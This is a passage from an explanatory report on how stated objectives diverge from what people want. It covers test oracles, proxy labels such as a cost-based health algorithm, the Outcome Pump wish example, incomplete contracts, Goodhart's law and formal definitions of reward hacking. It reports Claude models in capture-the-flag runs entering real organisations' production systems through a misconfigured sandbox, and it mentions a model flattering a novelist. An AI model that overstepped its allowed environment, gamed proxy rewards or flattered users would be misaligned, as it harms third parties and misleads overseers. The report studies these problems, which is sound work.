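The evaluation gap is a failure to enforce even the written requirements. It occurs when $E$ accepts a program that violates $R$ under conditions that $M$ includes, often because the tests did not cover those conditions. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, that found 7.8% of the patches the benchmark had counted as correct failed the original developers' tests.

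The sepsis model's problems fit this scheme fairly well. Testing on too few patients would leave an evaluation gap, a new hospital's different patients create a model gap, and Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis creates a requirement gap.

Closing one gap doesn't close the others. For the key-value store that never stored anything, a benchmark with unpredictable data would have been more realistic, but $R$ would still have lacked the requirement to store the data. Adding that requirement would not have made the benchmark more realistic.

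A formal proof can close the evaluation gap completely if the proof system is sound and the software that checks the proof is correct. Engineers have obtained such proofs for real systems, including the operating-system kernel seL4. The other two gaps stay open because $R$ and $M$ are premises of the proof. The hospital's developer could prove that the program always gives places to the three patients with the highest costs, but patient 1 would still not get a place.

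Krentsel and colleagues allow exceptions in small, closed domains. For example, an 8-bit adder is a circuit that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 255 and keeps only the last eight binary digits of the result. It has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. If the stakeholders want only the right sum, $R$ can specify that exactly and $M$ can include every case, so all three gaps can be closed. Once someone also cares about the circuit's speed or power use, $R$ and $M$ must be extended, and new gaps can appear. For open and changing systems, Krentsel and colleagues argue that evidence can narrow the requirement and model gaps but can't generally certify that they are closed. They therefore propose an assurance-revision loop, in which people keep correcting $R$, $M$ and $E$ after deployment.

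### The oracle problem in software testing

Software engineers were studying where test criteria come from long before AI agents wrote code. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "test oracle" to work by Howden in 1978. They define an oracle as a partial function $D$ that takes a record $a$ of what the tester did and observed, and returns true for acceptable behaviour or false for unacceptable behaviour. (It is partial because it may give no answer for some records.) They compare it with an imaginary ground truth oracle $G$, which always gives the right answer and which nobody can know except in the most trivial cases. An oracle is sound if

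$$D(a)\Rightarrow G(a),$$

and complete if $G(a)\Rightarrow D(a)$.

An oracle is unsound if it can produce a false acceptance. Suppose the hospital's pass mark is 90% of the attainable cost. The test then accepts the choice of patients 2, 4 and 5, which the hospital would reject if it knew the patients' needs, so the test is unsound. It also rejects the best choice, patients 1, 2 and 3, so it is incomplete too.

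Most of the literature concerns testing with no oracle, or only an expensive one. Zhang and colleagues quote a remark by Davis and Weyuker that there would be no need to write certain programs "if the correct answer were known". Labelled data supply an answer for every test case, but it may be the answer to a different question from the one the principal cares about, as a patient's bill is. This is arguably more awkward than having no oracle, because a tester without one at least knows that it is missing.

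Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the kind of oracle they dealt with. The largest group, 317 publications, dealt with oracles that judge behaviour against a formal specification and so carry over any error in it. Another 245 dealt with oracles derived from other material, such as an earlier version of the program. A further 76 dealt with oracles that look for obvious faults such as crashes, and the remaining 56 dealt with how to cope without an automated oracle.

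Language models now write tests and judge results. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) think the first thing to ask about a verdict is what authority supports it. They reviewed 83 studies. In 35, the authority was a description of the intended behaviour. In 17 it was the existing code or its tests, and in another 17 it was what the language model had learned in training. Seven relied on criteria that a person supplied, five on a separate implementation and two on an earlier version.

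Mughal and Bilal's running example is a leap-year function that should return false for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Suppose the programmer forgot about centuries and the function returns true. An oracle based on the existing code will accept this answer, while one based on the written rule will reject it, unless whoever wrote the rule also forgot about centuries. They hold that an oracle is only as trustworthy as its source, though they present this as a conceptual claim, not something their review measured.

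### Criteria from other sources

Testers don't have to take the criterion from the stated objective, which is a fair objection to the second step of the argument. In 42 of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the test oracle used no external specification.

Metamorphic testing, which compares a program's outputs on related inputs, is one way to bring in another criterion. Seca reports a distinction between two kinds of relation that testers can check. Some are necessary properties of the algorithm, so a violation reveals a fault in the program, which helps with verification. Others are properties that users expect, and a violation shows that the program does not do what they had in mind, which helps with validation.

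The hospital could take a patient's record, reduce the past bills, leave the diagnoses unchanged and see whether the patient drops in the ranking. If so, the program is probably predicting costs as intended, but that should worry anyone who wants places to be given according to need. The hospital can run this check without measuring need, but someone has to believe that bills alone shouldn't determine the ranking, and that belief isn't in the cost data.

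A criterion from another source may still contain the same error. Doctors who judge need by the thickness of a patient's file will favour people who have already had a lot of care, much as a measure based on medical bills would. A language model given no written criteria may also associate a thick file with greater need. The argument applies to the usual automatic test, which takes little work because the labels already exist, but not to every possible test.

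### Learning what one wants from the results

The proof also assumes that, before the test begins, the principal already wants either $W_0$ or $W_1$, but people often work out what they want by looking at results.

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), researchers asked nine practitioners to write automatic checks for a program that used a language model to pick out well-known entities from tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, let the participants mark outputs as good or bad, and looked for checks that agreed with their marks. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also had to grade outputs to discover their criteria. Two at first required every entity to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. Others had to work out whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike". One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until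 you see it." The researchers call this change in standards "criteria drift".

Looking at outputs helped these people find faults in their stated criteria, but they noticed the faults through their own reactions, which depended on what they wanted. In the terms of the proof, a person's grades are new data that could differ between $W_0$ and $W_1$. A check built from the old criterion would have kept returning the same result until somebody changed it.

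It is less clear whether criteria drift brings people closer to what they want. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have settled for what the model could manage. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people revised their criteria after evaluating outputs, and raises the question of how much of this was genuine drift and how much was a response to the particular outputs they saw. In the EvalGen study, one participant twice gave a bad mark to an output they did not consider bad, to be consistent with their earlier marks. The study was small, and its participants were experienced developers who had up to 40 minutes with the tool. But the researchers doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the participants kept adapting them to the outputs.

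Different people can also want different things from one system. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a software system has a single ground truth oracle, since one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's. It suggests letting the author of a proposed code change decide in practice. Choosing a principal similarly settles whose rejection counts as a failure in a given analysis, though not whether the hospital's director or its patients ought to decide what the programme is for. The argument then requires only that the principal would accept or reject the results on seeing them, even if they couldn't have said why beforehand.

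### Does every check need another check?

Suppose the hospital asks nurses to rate each patient's need and compares the ratings with the program's choices. The rating form is also a stated criterion, and it may be wrong, for instance because it gives higher scores to patients who complain a lot. The hospital could check the form against something else, but that check would have its own criterion, and so on without end. If a test can't reveal an error in its own criterion, it might seem that no series of tests can reveal a bad objective.

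This is an obstacle to certainty. Nobody can consult $G$ outside small domains like the adder, but a check can be useful without being certain. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes an oracle as a tool that helps someone decide whether a program passed, but that sometimes leads to the wrong decision. It may miss a fault or raise a false alarm. It still provides evidence about the objective if it raises the alarm more often for bad objectives than for good ones.

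Say the hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that cost is a bad objective. Suppose the nurses' ratings would raise an alarm 70% of the time if it is bad and 10% of the time if it is good. By Bayes' rule, an alarm raises the probability of a bad objective to

$$\frac{0.2\times0.7}{0.2\times0.7+0.8\times0.1}\approx 64\%,$$

and silence lowers it to about 8%. The test based on cost leaves it at 20% either way. The hospital didn't have to prove that the nurses were right before learning something from them. It did need a rough idea of how often they go wrong, and that estimate may itself be poor.

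An alarm shows which patient to look at, but not which criterion is at fault. If the nurses' high rating of patient 1 conflicts with the bills, either could be misleading, so someone with authority still has to look at the patient and decide.

If a second check also finds no error, the value of that result depends on whether the two checks make mistakes independently. With the same error rates and independent mistakes, the probability of a bad objective falls from 8% to about 3%. If the second group of nurses reads the same records and fills in the same form, and so always reaches the same verdict as the first, the probability stays at 8%. Krentsel and colleagues warn that extra AI reviewers who all work from the same requirements and environment model may examine the program more thoroughly without adding any evidence that the requirements capture what people want. For similar reasons, Mughal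 and Bilal treat agreement with an independently developed program as better support than agreement among several programs that one language model wrote.

The hospital might hope to end the regress by training a program on its director's past decisions and using that as the judge. But as Krentsel and colleagues point out, such a program could match every recorded decision and still differ from the director on new cases. The cat detector and the sofa detector likewise agreed on every picture in their collection. If every needy patient in the director's records also had high bills, no one could tell from the records whether the director was choosing by need or by cost.

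## How a stated objective comes to differ from what was wanted

The hospital in the six-patient example trained its program on bills because it had no record of need. The bills were a proxy label, which is a label a developer has and uses in place of one he lacks. Objectives go wrong in other ways too. Krentsel and colleagues trace the gap between what people want and what they write down to omission, ambiguity, conflict and change. Sometimes people also write down exactly what they want but are wrong to want it. These causes overlap, since a proxy label usually omits something, but ordinary tests miss each one for a slightly different reason.

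### Predicting cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools. The team had access, rare for outside researchers, to the algorithm's input data, its scores and the quantity it predicted.

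The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, including 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The algorithm calculated each patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, which included diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. Doctors received the details of other patients above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enrol them.

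The score predicted a patient's total medical costs in the coming year, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, actual costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Checking the algorithm for racial bias by comparing predicted with actual costs would have revealed very little.

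The researchers then compared the scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than White patients with the same score. If $R$ is the score, $C$ the cost, $H$ the number of chronic conditions, and $B$ and $W$ the two groups, then

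$$\mathbb{E}[C\mid R,B]\approx\mathbb{E}[C\mid R,W],\qquad \mathbb{E}[H\mid R,B]>\mathbb{E}[H\mid R,W].$$

Both can be true because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, on average $1,801 less a year for the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, the demands of work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and how doctors perceive Black patients.

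Some simplified algebra shows how this spending difference turns into a difference in health. Suppose a White patient with $H$ conditions costs $a+bH$ a year, and a Black patient with the same conditions costs $a+bH-d$. Two groups with the same score have the same expected cost, so their average numbers of conditions satisfy

$$a+bH_B-d=a+bH_W,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad H_B-H_W=\frac{d}{b}.$$

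If each extra condition added $1,800 to the bill and $d$ were $1,801, the Black patients would have about one more condition at every score. This is only an approximation, because real costs don't rise in a straight line. But $d$ and $b$ describe how much the health system spends on people, so improving the cost predictions would not change the gap.

The industry's own tests also could not show whether cost was the right thing to predict. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

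Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction to estimate how the bias affected the programme. They replaced the healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### The same data with a different label

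Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new programs on a random two thirds of the data, changing only the label. The first learned to predict total cost, the second learned to predict avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third learned to predict the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The results below come from the remaining third and describe the 3% of patients whom each program scored highest.

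| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each program comes first in the column for its own label. A developer who had chosen any of the three labels and tested the programs against it would have concluded that the label was a good choice. Within each of the first three columns, the programs differ by at most 4.4 percentage points, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom.

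The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since the sickest patients aren't always the ones a place would help most. The count depends partly on diagnoses, and people who seldom see a doctor probably have unrecorded illnesses, so the true difference in health between the two groups may have been larger than the measured one.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the data, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

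Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum, the manufacturer, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many kinds of data besides cost to select patients. That is true of the programme in the study, where doctors made most of the enrolment decisions, but it seems to have made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had used only the score and drawn patients at random within each score band, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health in each band.

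These numbers describe one product as it stood in the 2010s. New York regulators have since told Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. A 2024 federal rule also bars health-care providers and some other organisations from discriminating by race through "patient care decision support tools" (summarised in *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery). A court has struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but in June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services notified providers that the rule's core protections remained in effect (HHS, 2026). A ban on discrimination gives a hospital a reason to examine the labels its algorithms use, but the hospital still has to find better labels.

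*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, one of the tools researchers have built to help with that search. The study that introduced AEquity applied it to 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, and reports that this was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels in the table. However, someone had already chosen those three labels as candidates. The review *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* reports that researchers still often use medical expenditure or the number of visits to measure health, because health itself is hard to measure.

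### A wish with something left out

A person who isn't limited by the available data can still state an objective that leaves out most of what they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives an example. A man in a wheelchair is outside a burning building, and his elderly mother is trapped inside. He has a machine, the Outcome Pump, that doesn't take instructions in English, so he holds up a photograph of her, lets the scanners pick out her body, and sets the machine to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The machine achieves this through a gas main explosion that throws her body high into the air.

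The arithmetic of the Pump explains why it produces the explosion. Let $p(o)$ be the ordinary probability of an outcome $o$, and $r(o)$ the probability that the machine resets time if $o$ happens. An outcome lasts only if there is no reset, so the user ends up with $o$ with probability

$$P(o)=\frac{p(o)\,(1-r(o))}{\sum_{o'}p(o')\,(1-r(o'))}.$$

Yudkowsky's imaginary Outcome Pump resets time with a probability that depends on the outcome. In his example, if the Pump has a 99% chance of resetting after heads and a 1% chance after tails, a fair coin will come up tails 99 times out of 100. Now suppose a user sets the Pump to move their mother away from a burning building, favouring futures in which she ends up farther away. In these invented figures, a neighbour has one chance in 1,000 of carrying her 30 metres, and an exploding gas main has one chance in 10,000 of throwing her 100 metres. The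 Pump keeps one in a million of the futures in which she ends up 30 metres away and one in a thousand of those in which she ends up 100 metres away. The rescue therefore goes from being ten times as likely as the explosion to a hundredth as likely. Whether she survives has no effect on the reset probability. If the manufacturer tested the Pump by measuring how far it moved people, the explosion would count as an excellent result.

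The user can add a caveat against explosions by setting $r(o)=1$ for every future in which the building's materials scatter too widely. The machine then produces a future in which his mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Let $B$ be the set of futures that he would reject but that the machine favours over a safe rescue. Each caveat removes some futures from $B$ and shifts their probability to those that remain. The list of caveats is complete when $B$ is empty, but he can't tell whether it is empty without thinking of everything in it.

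People are bad at thinking of these futures because they don't consider plans they would find appalling. Yudkowsky compares the user to some early biologists who believed that selection for small populations would lead animals to restrain their breeding. In the laboratory, such selection produced cannibalism, especially of young females. The biologists had looked only for solutions they would have used themselves.

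Simple prohibitions also exclude things the user would accept. He would rather the family dog lived, but he would gladly accept its death if it died while fetching a fireman who saved his mother. So he needs to say how much each thing matters compared with the others, including things he has never had to compare. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He grants that a finite description of that morality exists, since a human brain is finite, but he thinks it would be very long.

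This is plausible for a machine that can bring about anything physically possible, but it seems too strong for a cat detector, which can only sort pictures into two groups. In a May 2024 note, Yudkowsky also denied that the essay predicts an AI system could not understand human values. The Pump has no mind, and his point was about how much information the objective has to contain. A language model may well be able to explain why nobody should blow up the building, but that knowledge helps only if its objective uses it.

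Krentsel and colleagues describe a recent omission involving language models. Anthropic's Claude models were taking part in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a participant breaks into a practice computer system to find a hidden token. The prompts said that there was no internet access. In three of the 141,006 runs reviewers examined, the models reached the real internet through an environment a partner had misconfigured, and entered the production systems of three organisations. They treated those systems as part of the exercise. The task didn't require a model to stop and alert someone when its surroundings contradicted its instructions, and a score for finding tokens gives no credit for stopping. The missing rule only partly explains what happened, because the organisers had also wrongly assumed that the environment was isolated.

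### Why nobody can write the complete version

Economists ran into this problem with contracts between people. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every situation that could arise. Even 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the supplier is late or the road is flooded, combine into more than a billion situations. A general rule can cover them all in one sentence, but it may be wrong in situations its author never considered.

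In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield apply the theory of incomplete contracts to the objectives people give machines. Contracts have gaps because the parties can't foresee everything, and because it may not be worth paying a lawyer to deal with something very unlikely. The parties also leave out some things that matter to them because a court couldn't check whether they happened. For example, an employer may care a great deal about how hard someone tries but still pay by the hour.

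Contracts between people work fairly well even though they leave terms out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to custom, law and common sense, which supply the missing terms, and to courts, which can supply them later if the parties disagree. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, although the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded for each box it delivers has only that reward to guide it, so its designer would have to include the vase in the objective or find some way to give the robot the background the worker already had.

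Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, compare specifying acceptable behaviour to writing laws without loopholes. They observe that people work hard to satisfy the letter of a law but not its spirit when they benefit from doing so. Legislators have had centuries of practice, but judges still have to interpret the laws they write. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues say it appears impossible to state the difference between right and wrong behaviour formally without listing every case.

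If they are right, Kozyrkov puts too much of the blame on the unskilled wisher. A skilled wisher would also leave gaps, some by accident and others because closing them would take more effort than seemed worthwhile. Skill would still help with the gaps that are easy to foresee.

### Spacecraft and aircraft

Engineers who write requirements for machines that mustn't fail make the same kinds of mistake. Robyn Lutz, in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), studied 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered a spacecraft came most often from differences between the documented requirements and what the system needed in order to work, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the system.

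Lutz's sample shows that testing can find bad requirements, but not how common they are in software generally, because it consists of errors that survived until late in development on two unusual projects. Integration testing joins the software to the parts it has to work with, and how those parts behave doesn't depend on what the requirements document says about them. A programmer who tested one module against its written requirements would have had nothing to check those requirements against.

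Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993. The pilots expected wind shear and a crosswind, so they flew the approach faster than usual and tilted the aircraft slightly into the crosswind, but by then the wind was mostly behind them. The aircraft touched down far along the runway on its right main wheels, and the left ones came down about nine seconds later.

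An A320 slows on the runway partly by using ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels down, and thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in flight, so the designers made the software keep them shut until the aircraft was on the ground, which it detected from the landing gear. The spoilers needed a load of about six tonnes on each side, or wheels on both sides turning fast enough, and the reversers needed the gear on both sides to be compressed. With the left wheels in the air and water on the runway, the aircraft met neither system's conditions for several seconds. It ran off the end of the runway, hit an embankment and caught fire, and two of the 70 people on board died.

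The investigators blamed the crew's decisions first, and the tailwind and wet runway used up much of the distance the pilots had left. The braking logic made things worse while working exactly as specified. It used weight and wheel speed as proxies for being on the ground, which worked well in most landings. If a tester had simulated a landing on one set of slowly turning wheels, the spoilers would have stayed shut, as specified, and the software would have passed. To find the flaw, someone had to ask whether an aircraft in that state was on the ground in the sense that mattered to its pilots.

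### Ambiguity, conflict and change

An ambiguous objective has more than one reasonable reading. Bengio and colleagues define goal misspecification as this kind of ambiguity, so their term is narrower than "specification error" in this report. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, some descriptions of faults were too vague to determine what a correct repair should do. To produce SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI hired software developers to screen the tasks, and it removed those with vague descriptions or with tests that rejected valid repairs. Tests usually don't reveal an ambiguity, because the person who writes them has already chosen a reading. If the networking team writes both the program that prioritises VIP traffic and its tests, the program will pass, and the billing team will discover later that the two teams read "VIP" differently.

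Two clear requirements can still conflict. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, a service must respond within a strict time limit and encrypt every request, but nobody has said which requirement takes priority. On a fast test network the service can do both, so it passes. When the network is slow, it has to break one of the requirements, and which one it breaks depends on how the program happens to be written.

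Developers often handle conflicts between aims by giving each aim a weight and adding up the results. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects to doing this in content moderation, where freedom of expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy conflict. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some human values have no common measure. If so, there are no correct weights for a developer to discover. Spizzirri also considers keeping every option that no other option beats on all counts, but a moderator still has to pick one of them, and the basis for that choice acts as a weighting. Berlin's view is influential but contested. Even if it is mistaken and correct weights do exist, a test that uses the developer's own weights won't reveal that they are wrong.

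An objective that was right when it was chosen can also become wrong later. A hospital that adopted a cost-based score in 2015 may have met every rule that applied at the time, but the 2024 rule on decision support tools added a new requirement. Testing the score on the old test set would still give the same result, because nobody had changed the labels.

Spizzirri thinks some changes even alter what a word means. Suppose people train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later the system becomes able to produce clear, convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answers. Transparency could now mean giving convincing explanations or giving true ones, and the original training doesn't distinguish between the two. One could also call this an omission that took a long time to show, since people presumably wanted true explanations all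 along but had no reason to say so while the system could hardly produce a convincing false one.

### When the principal is mistaken

In the cases so far, the principal knew what he wanted, or would have recognised it on seeing it, but had trouble writing it down. People also want things that are bad for them, or want things because they have the facts wrong. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), distinguishes several things a system might follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests. With some invented details, the case of the man who asked an AI agent to get him into a gym class can illustrate the differences.

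The man's instruction was to get him into the class. He presumably intended to get a place without taking anyone else's. The preferences the agent infers from his behaviour may be different again, since his records show that he skips most of the morning classes he books. Gabriel distinguishes these revealed preferences from informed ones, which are what the man would want if he knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. He might not want this class if he knew that it was for advanced students. His interests are what is actually good for him, which with an injured knee may be a week of rest. Gabriel also considers moral values, under which the people whose reservations the agent cancelled also matter.

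An objective can be right at one of these levels and wrong at another. An agent that books a free place in the class satisfies the instruction and the intention, but the class may still hurt the man's knee. Anyone who calls an objective wrong therefore needs to say what it fails to match. The standard adopted at the start is what the principal would accept on seeing the actual consequences. This is close to an informed preference, because he judges real results rather than a description of them. It corrects his mistakes about what would happen, but not his approval of something bad for him when he sees all the consequences.

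Suppose a novelist asks a language model for comments on a manuscript and gets undeserved praise. If he would be angry to find this out, the objective was wrong by this standard, though he may be delighted until then. If he knows the praise is flattery and still prefers it, the objective was right, and a friend who thinks he needs honest criticism is appealing to his interests rather than to what he wants. In both cases, the model will pass a test that counts how often users approve of its comments.

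The principal's past choices don't settle which case it is. Spizzirri points out that someone who picks one answer over another may be expressing a deep commitment or a passing whim, going along with other people, misunderstanding the options, or trying to influence what the system does next. The recorded choice is the same whatever the reason. He concludes that no amount of such data will resolve the question, because facts about what people choose can't establish what they ought to choose. That is true of what people ought to want, but whether a choice was a whim is a factual question, and a developer can learn something about it by asking people for their reasons or asking them again a month later.

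A confused principal may also have demands that conflict, so that she would reject every possible result. A gym manager might want every member to get into every class, no class to exceed twenty people, and no waiting lists. If thirty members turn up for one class, no booking system can meet all three demands, and changing its stated objective won't help until she gives something up.

The same deadlock can arise when several principals each know what they want but disagree. Obermeyer and colleagues call the cost label reasonable in one respect, because care-management programmes exist partly to save money. An insurer might have accepted the results, while a patient with many illnesses and low bills would have objected. Even the insurer had grounds for doubt, because the programmes save money by preventing emergencies and tend to increase spending on things like primary care, so avoidable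 cost fits its purpose better than total cost. Whether the label was wrong depends on whose acceptance counts, which no analysis of the algorithm can decide.

Voting doesn't always settle the choice either. Suppose three people must choose a label for the hospital. The patients' representative ranks chronic conditions first, avoidable cost second and total cost third. The insurer prefers avoidable cost, then total cost, then chronic conditions. The finance director, who wants something simple to calculate, prefers total cost, then chronic conditions, then avoidable cost. Two of the three prefer chronic conditions to avoidable cost, two prefer avoidable cost to total cost, and two prefer total cost to chronic conditions, so no label beats both of the others. This is Condorcet's paradox, known since the eighteenth century.

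Gabriel responds to disagreement by looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, without first settling whose beliefs are right. The three people might agree to let the patients' representative decide, to take turns, or to combine the labels as Optum and the researchers did. A procedure like that gives the hospital an objective it can defend, but whichever label it chooses, two of the three will still have preferred a different one.

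## Why a more capable system can make a bad objective more harmful

The clumsy agent in the gym example took nobody's place in the class. A weak system gives its user some protection from a bad objective because it doesn't find the behaviour that scores well but harms other people. This protection shrinks as systems get better at finding high scores.

Economists call a form of this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart's work on British monetary policy in the 1970s. The usual wording, which came later, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How much worse the measure becomes depends on the kind of error it contains.

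### How selection picks out the error

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 answers to a question, and a scoring program picks the answer with the highest score. Each answer's score is $U=V+E$, where $V$ is its true value to the user and $E$ is the scorer's error. Suppose $V$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

The score then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the winning answer scores about $3.24\times1.41\approx4.6$. Value and error have the same distribution, so on average each supplies half of that score, and the user gets an answer worth 2.3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal variables, which with means of zero is

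$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}.$$

The chosen answer is worth 2.3 rather than the 4.6 it scored, but that is still much better than the average answer, which is worth 0. A longer search keeps helping. The best of a million answers scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4. Half of the gain in score is error, but error of this sort never makes searching harmful.

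The even split depends on how rare extreme normal values are. A score of 4.6 is about 200 times as likely to come from a value of 2.3 and an error of 2.3 as from a value of 0 and an error of 4.6. If enormous errors are more common, this no longer holds. Suppose the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x$, for every $x$ above 1, so that one answer in 1,000 gets at least 1,000 points it doesn't deserve. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. The best of 1,000 answers will now usually score more than 500. The density of the error near a large $u$ is proportional to $1/u^2$, so it hardly matters to the score whether the answer is good or bad, and

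$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]\approx\frac{2}{u}.$$

The winning answer is worth about 0.002 on average. The user might as well have picked one at random.

The user ends up worse off than that only if the scorer overrates answers that are worse than average. In another invented case, half of the model's answers are useless and score 0, 49% are good and score 1, and 1% are fluent but useless fabrications that score 2. Across all these answers, score and quality have a correlation of 0.92.

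| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Chance that it is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 49% |
| 6 | 1.04 | 93% |
| 30 | 1.26 | 74% |
| 100 | 1.63 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | below 0.01% |

A set of six answers nearly always includes a good one and seldom a fabrication, but a set of 1,000 almost always includes a fabrication, which is then chosen over the good answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs an example with a similar result, in which training on a reward that had looked predictive lowers the share of acceptable outputs.

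### A formal definition of reward hacking

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), the definition compares two reward functions, one for the proxy and one for what the designer wants. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under each. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

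$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. If no two policies allow this, the pair of reward functions is unhackable.

Two reward functions are obviously unhackable on a set of policies if they are equivalent (they rank the policies in the same order) or if one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same value). Skalse and colleagues prove that no other pair is unhackable if the set contains an open set, which is roughly some policy together with all those whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, in which every state is reachable and rewards depend only on the current step. The policies are stationary, so the probability of each action depends only on the current state.

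The set of all stationary policies satisfies this condition. So does the set of policies whose proxy reward is within any fixed positive margin of the best possible, so the theorem still applies when a designer rules out systems that score badly on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, at 1 each. If the robot must either always or never clean a given room, this pair is unhackable. If it can also act at random, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks some policies the wrong way round. A policy that cleans only the attic, and does so half of the time, scores 0.5 by both measures, while one that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 by the proxy and 1 by the owner's values. For any finite set of policies, at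 least two of which visit states and take actions at different rates, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent nor trivial.

Yet the owner of this robot has little to worry about. The best policy by the proxy cleans two rooms out of three, and nothing suggests that training would lead the robot to switch from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning half an attic. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts instead from a proxy that correlates with the true reward in the situations that some base policy encounters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the resulting definition, under which such a proxy is hackable only if its best policy earns less true reward than the base policy. The robot's proxy would therefore not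 count as hackable if the base policy cleaned one room.

### The car that never merges

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether training does find the harmful policies. They built nine flawed proxies for the true reward in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, varied the size of the agents' networks by factors of 100 to 10,000, and also measured the true reward.

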